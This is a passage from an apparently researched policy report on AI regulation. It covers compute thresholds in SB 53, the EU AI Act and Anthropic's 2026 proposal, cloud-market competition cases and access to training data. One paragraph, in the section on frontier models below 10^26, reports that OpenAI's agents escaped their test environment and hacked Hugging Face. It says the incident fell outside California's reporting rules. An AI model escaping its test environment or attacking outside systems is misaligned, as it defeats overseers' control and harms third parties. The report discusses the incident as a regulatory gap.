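Falling computing prices also change which projects a threshold covers. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered some fine-tuned models if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million at the market price of cloud computing. As computing gets cheaper, $10 million buys more operations, so a threshold in dollars exempts larger projects each year, while a threshold in operations gradually reaches companies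 with less money.

### Anthropic's proposal of June 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure was no longer enough. He wanted the US to treat frontier models somewhat like aircraft, with mandatory tests by a qualified third party for any model above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government would be able to block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

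Anthropic (2026) supplied the details in a policy framework published with the essay. A developer would have to meet both parts of the trigger:

- It develops models that take more than 10^25 operations to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

An agency would review these criteria at least once a year. The independent evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report and publish its own assessment. The agency could fine the developer, stop it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict one already in use. Under one option in the framework, the agency could act only on the developer's or evaluator's findings, not on its own view of the risk.

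That makes the evaluator's independence very important. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories that invite them in. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a state panel has since recommended considering whether officials should assign the auditors. In its framework, Anthropic suggests random assignment in some high-stakes cases.

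Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to protect its own dominance. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, made a similar objection in the autumn, when a bill Anthropic had drafted was circulating in Congress. He said that a threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He put the leading models at around 10^27, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

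Sacks is right that 10^25 operations are within reach of a start-up. They cost about $10 million at 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic and an assumed $3 per chip-hour, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. But the June framework would cover a start-up that trained such a model only if it also earned or spent hundreds of millions of dollars. His objection is much stronger against a threshold based on compute alone. By the end of November, Amodei had gone further and proposed that companies assess the risks before training a model as well as before releasing it.

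### Frontier models below 10^26

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in a post on measuring AI progress that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reported the disclosure, which damages the case for the 10^26 threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capability in a statement covered by IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

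Kaplan was replying to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for an industry-wide limit on pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. Kaplan compared it with scores on an index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
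| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models are nearly equal after pretraining but differ by 22 points in capability, and Kaplan attributes gaps of this kind to reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable.

These figures are evidence against any rule that counts only pretraining compute, but weaker evidence against a rule like California's, which adds later training to the total. The disclosure about Claude's total compute is more direct evidence against that kind of rule, and it also weakens Sacks's comparison. If a model can advance the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations, then some frontier models use less than ten times 10^25 operations.

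A company can fall under SB 53 even when most of its models do not. If any one of Anthropic's models exceeded 10^26 training operations, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. It must then have a safety framework, but the law does not require a transparency report for each of its smaller models. The same people and security protect the models above and below the threshold, which is a good practical argument for regulating companies.

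Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, and McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations to reach would take about 1.1×10^25 two years later. A tenfold cut in the threshold would then be out of date in just over two years.

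Belfield and Anthropic disagree about what the threshold is for. Belfield expected governments to raise it over time so that it would always cover only the few largest systems. Anthropic wants to lower it because models of a given ability keep getting cheaper, so a threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger has to come down. A legislature has to choose between these aims before it can know whether to raise or lower the threshold.

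McCandlish also blamed the 10^26 compute threshold for leaving a recent incident outside regulation. OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the repository of models and datasets. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Lowering the compute threshold might not have been enough to require a report. Even Anthropic's June framework would require one for loss of control only if somebody died or was injured, or if the incident met another part of its definition, such as deceiving the developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk.

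### Keeping each run in the pool below the line

The largest run that the hypothetical pool allows would use 5% of the cluster for 60 days. At full speed it would perform about 1.3×10^26 operations, but at 40% utilisation it would perform about 5.2×10^25, which is about five times the EU's threshold and about half of California's.

| Rule | Trigger | Result for the pool |
|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, models | More than 10^26 operations | Each run is below |
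| US order of 2023, clusters | More than 10^20 operations per second | The cluster is five times above |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Each run is above |
| SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Each run is below |
| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10^25 operations, plus a revenue or spending test | Each run is above, and the members would probably meet the money test |

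The cap therefore keeps each run out of review in California, whatever the members' reason for choosing it. A run would need 77% utilisation to cross the threshold within 60 days. The whole cluster could perform about 10^27 operations every 60 days across twenty runs, none of which would count as a frontier run.

Later training could push a model over the threshold, because SB 53 also counts the compute used for later modifications. If a member trains a model for 60 days and then improves it in a second run of the same size, the total is about 1.04×10^26 operations, just over the threshold. The members could avoid this by starting a new model each time or making the second run slightly shorter.

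The members have probably trained larger models on their own chips, so they would still be frontier developers under SB 53 and need safety frameworks. But if they extended the same limit on chips and days to their own machines, few of their new models would cross 10^26 operations, and the public would learn about fewer models. If the cap instead limited operations actually performed to 1.3×10^26, a model could exceed California's threshold by 30%.

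### Power over chips and data

In Europe, each of the pool's runs would trigger a review of the resulting model. The reviewer would ask whether the model could escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon. The trigger would give the reviewer no reason to ask why the members refused a fifth developer, whether their dataset licence was exclusive or whether they had agreed to keep the cap on their own machines.

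The clearest gap in these laws is companies that own chips but train no large models. A cloud company could hold a tenth of the world's AI compute and decide which developers get it, yet have no duties under SB 53, because the law applies to developers. The financial tests in these laws do not close the gap, because they only narrow the group of developers already above the compute threshold. The EU's Digital Markets Act instead uses revenue and user numbers to identify companies that stand between businesses and their customers.

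The cluster threshold in the 2023 order came closest to addressing power over an input. It applied to anyone who possessed a large enough cluster, including an owner that rented out every chip. Such an owner would have had to report the cluster's location and computing power. But the government would not have learned who could use the cluster or on what terms, and the order gave it no power to change either.

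Annex XIII comes closer to capturing customers' dependence on a model, because it lets the Commission consider whether the model has 10,000 business users. Many companies might struggle to replace such a model. But designation imposes safety and security duties, not a duty to serve those customers fairly. The dataset criterion concerns size and quality, so a small archive that one company controls exclusively would not stand out.

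In November 2026, California's panel made two recommendations that go beyond single training runs. One would require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. This would show how a company divides its chips between uses, but not whom it turns away. The other would have the state fund CalCompute, a public cloud meant to widen access. If it were large enough, CalCompute could serve a developer that a company had turned away, without anyone having to review the refusal. The panel's recommendations need legislation to take effect, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

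A review trigger based on control over chips would need to count all the capacity a company can allocate, including what it rents to others, and combine the capacity of companies that have agreed on how to use it. A fixed threshold would also become outdated. The pool's cluster is five times the 2023 threshold but has only about 1% of the world's AI compute, and that share falls as other companies build more. The pool's members have 70% of the compute suited to the largest runs, which is much better evidence of power, but none of these laws measures that share.

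## 2023 to 2026: tests of market position for cloud computing

A cloud company can decide which developers get chips without crossing any of the thresholds for AI models. Competition authorities apply a different test, assessing how strong a company's market position is and how easily its customers could leave. Between 2023 and 2026, the EU and the UK investigated the largest cloud companies on these grounds, while the US studied their contracts with two leading AI developers.

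A company's measured market strength depends on what the authority counts. Amazon Web Services (AWS) had 28% of the world cloud market in the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft's Azure 21% and Google Cloud 14%, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. In Europe, AWS had 30% and Azure 25%, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* (2026). These shares cover everything companies run in the cloud, including payroll and online shops. Google ranks third worldwide by this measure, but Epoch AI estimates it owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

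### Investors that were also suppliers

In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand documents for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The FTC technology staff's report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes the terms of the partnerships but does not assess whether they were legal. To protect trade secrets, the staff often wrote only that "at least one" partnership contained a term, without naming the companies.

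The table gives the publicly reported amounts.

| Partnership | Investment | Developer's commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment tied to the latest $4 billion invested |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Much of the money therefore returned to the investor as revenue. In 2023 Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years. If Amazon bought $4 billion of Anthropic shares, got the $4 billion back in cloud fees and spent $3 billion providing the service, it would own the shares for a net outlay of $3 billion. FTC staff call this circular spending and suggest it may reduce how much an investor can lose. One cloud company noted internally that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its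 partner ran out of money.

Cloud companies gained little voting power from their investments in AI developers. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft had only an observer's seat on OpenAI's board, which it gave up in 2024. Other terms affected the developers' business more directly. At least one investor was entitled to advance notice of important decisions, and at least one developer had to keep the models on its investor's cloud as up to date as those it sold directly, so it could not launch a new model on its own service first.

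The investors also learned a great deal about their competitors, since all three were building their own AI models. One document described a partnership as a "bridge" until the cloud company's own model became competitive. One investor saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and at least one had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. In exchange, the developers got discounted computing and technical help, and at least one sought training data from its investor's products.

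Developers outside the partnerships had trouble getting chips. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing and could not sign long contracts. Another internal document contained a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate amount of scarce capacity. These documents suggest that customers who cannot commit for years wait longest when chips are scarce. They are weak evidence that cloud companies favoured their partners, because a shortage alone would produce the same complaints.

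The FTC staff also worried that the developers would find it hard to switch cloud providers. OpenAI's public code suggests that its move to Azure was still under way 17 months after it signed with Microsoft in 2019. Amazon and Google design chips that are available only through their own clouds, so a developer that relies on those chips has to rewrite software to switch.

OpenAI has since gained more freedom than the staff might have expected. It also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave, and in April 2026 it and Microsoft agreed to end Microsoft's exclusive right to sell its models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue from the products it resells. A start-up with one cloud supplier and no famous product would have less bargaining power.

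When the FTC released the report, Chair Lina Khan said that such partnerships could lock developers in and deprive start-ups of key inputs. Two commissioners supported the report only in part, as the title of the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) indicates. Ferguson replaced Khan as chair three days after the release. The study made public some terms that the companies had kept confidential, but it could not change them.

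### ChatGPT subscribers go to court

In *Bryant et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), a proposed class action in California, ChatGPT subscribers alleged that Microsoft had used its exclusive cloud deal to restrain OpenAI as a competitor and inflate OpenAI's prices. They said the deal kept OpenAI from buying enough computing power, which limited what it could supply and made subscribers pay more.

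Microsoft answered that the injury the ChatGPT subscribers claimed was indirect and speculative, according to Amy Miller's *Microsoft wants ChatGPT subscribers' US claims sent to arbitration or dismissed* (2026). It also pointed out that the subscribers had bought from OpenAI, not Microsoft, according to TechRadar's *A secret agreement Microsoft urges judge to throw out claims it colluded*. Dreid's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the judge dismissed the antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration.

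Microsoft's arguments match limits that US courts place on antitrust suits for damages. A plaintiff's loss must follow closely enough from the restraint, and calculating it must not require too much guesswork. OpenAI would have found it easier to meet those conditions, since it was Microsoft's direct customer. But it had agreed to the exclusive deal and taken Microsoft's money, so it had much less reason to sue than its subscribers did. The case was dismissed before any trial on whether exclusivity had raised prices.

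### How a company becomes a gatekeeper

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on companies that the EU designates as gatekeepers, without requiring an injured customer to sue first. A gatekeeper must meet three conditions, and the Act presumes that a company meets each one if it reaches certain numerical thresholds.

| Condition | Numbers that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | €7.5 billion in annual EU turnover for three years, or an average market value of €75 billion in the last year, with the same service in at least three member states |
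| Important gateway between businesses and end users | 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| Entrenched and durable position | The user numbers above in each of the last three years |

A company that meets the numerical thresholds has to notify the European Commission. If it believes it is an exception, it has to make that case itself. The Commission can also investigate a company that does not meet the thresholds and designate it if it meets the three conditions anyway. Under this qualitative route, the Commission considers factors such as the company's size, its position in related markets and the cost of switching.

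The user thresholds suit a social network better than a cloud company. Most AWS customers are businesses, and someone who checks a bank balance on a phone may depend on AWS without being its customer. A cloud company could therefore be essential to tens of millions of people and still fall below the threshold for end users.

### Amazon and Microsoft below the numbers

In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into AWS and Azure under the qualitative route of the Digital Markets Act. It opened a third into whether the Act's existing duties suit cloud services, according to *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services under the Digital Markets* (2025).

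The Commission gave its preliminary view on 25 June 2026. It concluded that both services should be designated, although neither met the numerical thresholds. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) lists the evidence:

- AWS and Azure were the largest and second-largest cloud services in the EU, and had led the market for many years.
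- Their capacity and investment seemed to have significantly outpaced those of competitors.
- Their large customer bases appeared to face high switching costs.
- AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor when customers chose a cloud, and the two companies appeared to keep much of the extra demand that AI created.

The Commission also noted that both companies were already gatekeepers for other services, which it took as a sign of their impact on the EU market.

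Neither company's European share would normally be enough to show dominance under ordinary EU competition law, where courts presume dominance at a market share of about 50%. The Digital Markets Act does not require dominance, so it is easier to apply to AWS than the *Bronner* rule on access to essential facilities, which covers only dominant companies.

The final decision was still pending in early December 2026. The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny under EU’s tech* (2026) reported that Bloomberg's sources expected it in November. CNA reported on 30 November that it was due within weeks, and IT之家's *路透社：亚马逊 / 微软最赚钱的云业务在欧洲恐将列入“守门人”，面临最严监管* (2026) still described the designation as a plan on 4 December. If the Commission designates the services, the companies will have six months to comply.

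Amazon and Microsoft object for different reasons. AWS says that European customers already have plenty of choice and that the EU's rules overlap, citing the Data Act, which covers access to data and switching between cloud services. The complaint about overlap is reasonable for the cost of leaving, because from January 2027 the Data Act will bar cloud companies from charging customers to switch. It is weaker for self-preferencing, where a company treats its own products better than those of competitors that depend on it.

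Microsoft complains that regulators are ignoring Google Cloud's growing power. For general cloud services, the Commission has good reason to start with the two largest companies. Leaving out Google is harder to defend for AI, because Google owns so many of the chips. However, Google uses many of them itself, and chips it has never rented out give it no power over existing customers.

Designation would help AI developers that already rent from AWS much more than those AWS has turned away. The Act's current duties include limits on self-preferencing, and rules to help customers move their data and combine services from different companies, which could make it easier for existing customers to leave AWS. Developers that AWS has turned away would gain less because the Act's duty to offer fair terms of access covers app stores, search engines and social networks but not cloud services. CNA's sources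 said that new conditions would apply to AWS and Azure but declined to describe them.

### The UK finds a problem and accepts promises

UK law gives the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) a similar power, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The CMA can designate a company with strategic market status in a digital activity linked to the UK if three things are true:

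1. The company has substantial and entrenched market power in that activity, judged by looking at least five years ahead.
2. Its position is strategically significant. Very large size can be enough, as can many other companies' reliance on the service, or the company's power to extend its position into other activities or influence how others behave.
3. Its group has annual turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK.

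The UK's turnover figures only exclude smaller companies and, unlike the EU's numbers, create no presumption that larger ones qualify for designation. Designation by itself brings few duties, because the CMA then writes rules for the particular company.

The CMA had already investigated the cloud market under an older law, the Enterprise Act 2002. An independent group of CMA panel members published its decision on 31 July 2025, after nearly 22 months. The group found that AWS and Microsoft both held significant market power, and that fees and technical barriers made it hard for customers to switch clouds or use several at once, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United Kingdom* (2026). The main fees were egress fees, which a cloud company charges for moving data out. The group recommended that the CMA prioritise investigating both companies for strategic market status, according to the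 CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*.

On 31 March 2026, the CMA's board decided not to open strategic market status (SMS) investigations into the two companies' cloud services. It accepted voluntary commitments from both companies to reduce egress fees and make their services work better with other clouds. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions around* reports that the board cited market developments since the inquiry group's decision, including changes the two companies had made.

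Kip Meek, who had chaired the investigation, called the result "perfectly sensible and pragmatic" in The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*. He thought a voluntary approach reduced the risk of unintended consequences. Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud provider, replied that voluntary commitments are hard to enforce. In Tech Policy Press' *How the UK Retreated on Cloud and Called Its Local Media Band-Aid*, a critic objected that the CMA had negotiated the commitments in private and left Amazon with no binding requirements.

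In October 2026 the CMA reviewed what the companies had done and said that they could do more, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). In November it asked cloud developers for evidence about how customers control who can use their systems and about Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines. Both can affect switching. This suggests that the companies' promises covered too little, though it doesn't show that the companies broke them.

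Microsoft may still face binding rules. In October the CMA proposed giving it strategic market status in business software, after an investigation that began in May. That investigation also lets the CMA examine the terms for customers running Microsoft's software on other companies' clouds, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*. Amazon has no comparable software business under investigation.

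### Why similar findings led to different results

The Commission and the CMA's investigators largely agreed about the facts, and both found two powerful companies whose customers had trouble leaving. The results differed mainly because the CMA's board could choose which investigations to open. It did not have to investigate AWS for strategic market status, even though the investigators had found that AWS had market power. Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments to address cloud market* (2026) calls the settlement exceptional, because the CMA accepted commitments without opening such an investigation.

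The UK's choice was faster. Customers could benefit from commitments made in March 2026, whereas AWS and Azure would not have to comply fully with the EU's rules until about mid-2027, even if the Commission acted in December. But the EU's rules will be much easier to enforce. By autumn 2026 the Commission had fined Apple €500 million, Meta €200 million and Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, according to The Business Times. In the UK, a company that breaks a voluntary commitment risks only a new investigation, which the CMA's board would again have to decide to open.

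The UK commitments cover leaving a cloud provider and using several providers together, but not who gets chips during a shortage. A start-up that cannot rent enough chips from AWS gains little from being able to move its data out more cheaply.

### Suppliers that banks cannot replace

The EU has another designation system, which was made for financial stability and does not depend on market power. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers technology companies that banks, insurers and other financial firms rely on. Three EU supervisory agencies decide together which suppliers are critical. They consider four things:

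- **Effect of a failure.** They ask how far a large breakdown at the supplier would disrupt financial services.
- **Importance of the customers.** A supplier to very large banks matters more than one with the same number of small customers.
- **Reliance for essential work.** This includes indirect reliance, so ten banks with ten different software suppliers may all depend on one cloud.
- **Lack of substitutes.** There may be few alternatives, or it may be too difficult to move data and work to another supplier.

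On 18 November 2025, the day the Commission opened its cloud investigations, the agencies published their first list of 19 critical suppliers, including AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud. Google was included despite its lower market share because the agencies assessed how a supplier's failure would affect financial firms.

| System | What it looks for | AWS | Microsoft's cloud | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
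| Digital Markets Act | Gateway with an entrenched position | Decision pending | Decision pending | Not investigated |
| UK strategic market status | Entrenched market power and strategic significance | Voluntary commitments | Voluntary commitments | Not recommended for investigation |
| DORA | Financial firms' dependence and lack of substitutes | Designated | Designated | Designated |

DORA's duties concern reliability. An official overseer can demand information, inspect a critical supplier and recommend changes. If the supplier ignores the recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, require financial firms to stop using it. The overseer cannot make a cloud company serve a new customer or lower its prices.

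The trigger could still be useful for AI compute, although this would extend it well beyond finance. An authority could ask how many developers would have to stop training if a cloud company cut them off, and how long they would need to move. It would need evidence such as OpenAI's long move to Azure. Indirect reliance would matter too, since an AI start-up may rent from a small cloud company that rents its own chips from a larger one. But a test of existing dependence misses developers that never got any chips, so an authority would have to count refused applicants separately.

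### Four members and no gatekeeper

If the four members of the hypothetical pool have equal shares, each holds 17.5% of the compute suited to the largest training runs. That is less than Azure's share of the European cloud market. Together they hold 70%, which is more than AWS and Azure's combined 55%. The markets are different, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that the members' apparent market position depends heavily on whether an authority adds their shares together.

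The Digital Markets Act would probably not cover the pool. It applies to a single company together with others under common control, and an agreement to share a cluster does not put four independent developers under common control. Even if the pool were a separate company, it would have only four business users, too few to meet the Act's quantitative test. It would also be unlikely to meet the qualitative test, because a cluster closed to outsiders is hardly a gateway between businesses and their customers. A member might be a gatekeeper for some other service, but its duties for that service would not extend to the pool.

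Strategic market status has the same weakness, since the CMA designates one company or group at a time. The older Enterprise Act fits the pool better. Under it, the CMA can investigate a whole market if it suspects that a feature of that market, which can be the conduct of several companies, harms competition in the UK. No member has to be dominant, and the CMA can order remedies itself. But such an investigation is slow. The cloud investigation took 22 months, in which each twentieth of the pool's cluster could complete eleven 60-day runs, one after another.

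An FTC study could also cover all four members at once, just as the 2024 orders went to five companies, and the FTC would not have to calculate a market share first. If it decided to open a study, it could ask why the members chose the 5% cap, whether they had promised to follow it on their own machines and why they rejected the fifth developer. The study might uncover such an agreement, but the FTC would have to bring a separate case to stop it.

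Customers of the four developers might have a somewhat better claim than the ChatGPT subscribers who sued Microsoft. If the cap raised the price of a developer's chatbot, its subscribers would have bought directly from a company that had agreed to the cap. They would still have to show what a larger model would have offered and at what price, which could be just as speculative. They might also be worse placed on arbitration, because a customer who sues their own supplier, as the ChatGPT subscribers did not, may be bound by an arbitration clause in its terms. Few customers would bother if each had to bring a separate claim over $20 a year.

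How DORA applied would depend on what the pool's chips were used for. If they only trained new models, a breakdown would delay those models but not interrupt a bank's work. If the members also used the cluster to answer requests from banks, four apparently separate suppliers would share a point of failure. DORA looks at indirect reliance to find this kind of problem, and the members' modest market shares would not matter.

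To measure the pool's market share, an authority would first have to see the agreement, including any side promises. The combined 70% is the right figure only if the members have promised to follow the cap everywhere. If the cap applies only to the shared cluster, each member still decides alone what to do with its other chips.

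## 2024 to 2026: training data, shared repositories and deals below merger thresholds

The pool's members share a licensed dataset as well as chips. Data can be copied but chip time cannot, so when a developer cannot get data, somebody has usually decided to withhold it. Some of those decisions protect privacy or help writers earn a living, so a reviewer has to ask why the data is unavailable as well as who controls it.

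### How copyable data becomes scarce

An owner of training data can shut developers out by licensing it exclusively to one customer. A non-exclusive licence can have a similar effect if few developers can afford it. In 2024 Google agreed to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year for access to its users' posts, and OpenAI signed its own agreement with Reddit three months later. That summer Reddit began blocking search engines that had not accepted its terms, and new posts stopped appearing in Microsoft's Bing. Reddit said the block was unrelated to the Google agreement.

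Many other sites now restrict crawlers, the programs that copy web pages automatically. In July 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, published an audit of about 14,000 web domains used in three public training datasets, including C4, a collection of web text from 2019. The researchers read each site's terms of service and its robots.txt file, where the owner states what crawlers may copy. In a single year, robots.txt files had come to fully restrict about 5% of all the text in C4 and 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4.

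These figures measure what site owners requested in robots.txt, which crawlers can ignore. Owners have since begun to use technical barriers. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, started blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. The audit is therefore better evidence of a trend than of how much of the web is closed today. The restrictions also affect developers unequally. Anyone can still download C4's text from 2019, but only companies that crawled the web before the blocks began have copies of what was published between 2019 and the blocks.

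Many large sites admit only a handful of crawlers, but nearly all admit Google's search crawler because they depend on appearing in its search results, according to a European Commission finding reported in PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (2026). Google's crawler did about half of all web crawling in May 2025, according to a figure in the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026).

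### Google's search records

Some data exists only because a company already has users. Google records what people search for, which results they see and which ones they click. It uses these records to improve its results, which attracts more users and produces more records. A competitor cannot buy this data elsewhere or collect it without users of its own.

The Digital Markets Act requires Google, as a gatekeeper, to share anonymized search data with other search engines on fair terms. Google began offering a dataset in March 2024. By July 2026, the dataset had one licensee, which had bought only a small sample.

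One reason was Google's privacy filter, which left out any query that fewer than 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed in exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. PPC Land reports that Google's filters removed 90% to 100% of unique queries but only 30% to 40% of total searches, because a few common queries make up much of the total. The rare queries are the most valuable to a small search engine, which seldom sees them itself.

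On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to offer different terms. The table compares the old terms, as described by PPC Land, with the new ones, taken from the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

| Term | Google's offer | Commission's order |
|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | Excluded | Eligible if they offer web search |
| Main privacy filter | At least 30 users typed the same query | Removes rare terms and very long queries, and puts each user in a group of at least 1,000 with the same location, device type and language |
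| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days, and otherwise as close as feasible to what Google uses itself |
| Longest access | Three years | Five years |
| Price | €1.6 million to €9.9 million for a full quarterly dataset | Usually the extra cost of sharing, plus a reasonable return |

An applicant does not have to prove that the data is indispensable, as it would under *Bronner*, but it must have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have operated there for two years, or be less than two years old with more than €50 million in investment. An independent auditor must approve its safeguards before it receives any data. These conditions protect the people whose searches are in the dataset, but they exclude a start-up that needs the data to attract its first users.

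The order also forbids recipients to train general-purpose AI models on the data. A chatbot company can use the data to find better web pages to base its answers on (grounding), but not to build its next model. This is the clearest existing example of compulsory data sharing that reaches AI developers, but it has almost no effect on control of training data.

Google argued that the Commission's early proposals endangered privacy, and said its security team had linked queries to named users in less than two hours. According to PPC Land, Google also contacted more than 60 outside parties about the public consultation, at least 30 of them responded to the Commission, and Google confirmed that it had paid several respondents to take part. The number of submissions for and against would therefore have been a poor measure of public opinion, but the Commission says it judged every submission on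 its merits.

Google must start sharing data in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that Google has appealed to the EU's General Court and requested interim relief. In the UK, by contrast, the CMA's *Google search data portability conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to provide free tools for moving a user's search data to another company if the user agrees. This avoids the problem of anonymity, but a small search engine has to persuade users one at a time to move their data.

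### The EU case over publishers' content

Google also uses other people's work in its AI products. AI Overviews are summaries that appear above ordinary search results, and AI Mode answers questions in the style of a chatbot. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation under Article 102 of the EU treaty, which prohibits a company from abusing a dominant position. The Commission's *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google* sets out two concerns about how Google gets the content it uses.

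Publishers may have been unable to keep their pages out of AI answers without losing their place in Google Search, which many depend on for readers. People who upload videos to YouTube must let Google train AI models on those videos and are not paid for it, while YouTube's policies bar competing developers from training on the same videos.

To win, the Commission would have to show that Google is dominant and abused that position. The complaint that Google keeps rivals away from YouTube's videos fits the familiar idea that a dominant company may not unfairly exclude competitors. The complaint about unfair terms concerns exploitation of publishers and creators, a focus that Macfarlanes call more novel. The Commission's September 2026 guidelines on abuse of dominance leave out exploitation, according to the National Law Review's *Brussels Regulatory Brief* (2026), so they will not help much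 here. It will also be hard to say what payment would have been fair if publishers never had a real chance to refuse.

The case was still open in the autumn of 2026. In July the Commission asked publishers whether they would use a new opt-out that Google had announced, and CNA's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* reports that their answers could decide the outcome. On 29 October, five French organisations of publishers and digital marketers filed a complaint to support the investigation. They had measured their traffic before and after Google introduced the AI features in France on 22 July. Journal du Net's *Les éditeurs en ligne portent plainte contre Google* cites sources who describe a general decline in traffic that varied widely between sites. Such a comparison is useful, but it cannot separate the effect of the AI features from other changes that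 summer.

A French press association has also asked the national competition authority to make Google pay (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). While the Commission has a case open, national authorities cannot apply EU competition rules to the same practices, so the association may need to base its request on different conduct or different law.

### The UK's opt-out

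The UK acted faster because it did not have to prove abuse. The CMA gave Google strategic market status in general search in October 2025. Any rule it writes for a company with that status must serve one of three purposes set by statute, be of a type the statute permits and be proportionate. The CMA must also consider the likely benefits for consumers.

On 3 June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to let publishers withhold their search content from its AI products. The order covers grounding and training, including fine-tuning. Google may not rank a site lower in ordinary search results for opting out, but it does not have to remove content its models have already learned from. Most duties took effect after six months, in early December, and the right to withhold individual pages follows in March 2027, according to Southern (2026), in *Google Must Let Websites Opt Out Of AI Search Features In UK*.

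Some publishers wanted Google to use a separate crawler for AI so they could block it themselves. The CMA rejected this as too expensive, because even a small cost for each site adds up across the whole web. It accepted that the benefits of its own rule were hard to state precisely, but thought they could be very large.

The order has two important gaps. Google may still use open datasets that contain a publisher's work, even if the publisher has opted out, because the CMA reasoned that anyone can use those datasets. The order also sets no payment for publishers. Publishers told the CMA that AI Overviews were too prominent for them to leave, and the CMA has promised further measures if needed.

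An opt-out gives a publisher bargaining power only if losing that publisher's content would hurt Google. If one newspaper withdraws its report of a football match, Google can summarise another's. Publishers would have more power if they all withdrew together until Google paid, but in the United States that would closely resemble the boycott by Washington's trial lawyers.

### When developers buy data together

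The same competition law limits buyers. Suppose an archive is worth $10 million to each of four AI developers. If they negotiate separately and each pays $5 million, the owner earns $20 million. If they agree to make one offer of $8 million for a licence covering all four, the owner earns $12 million less for the same data. The owner may then spend less on adding to the archive, and the developers' customers may eventually suffer too.

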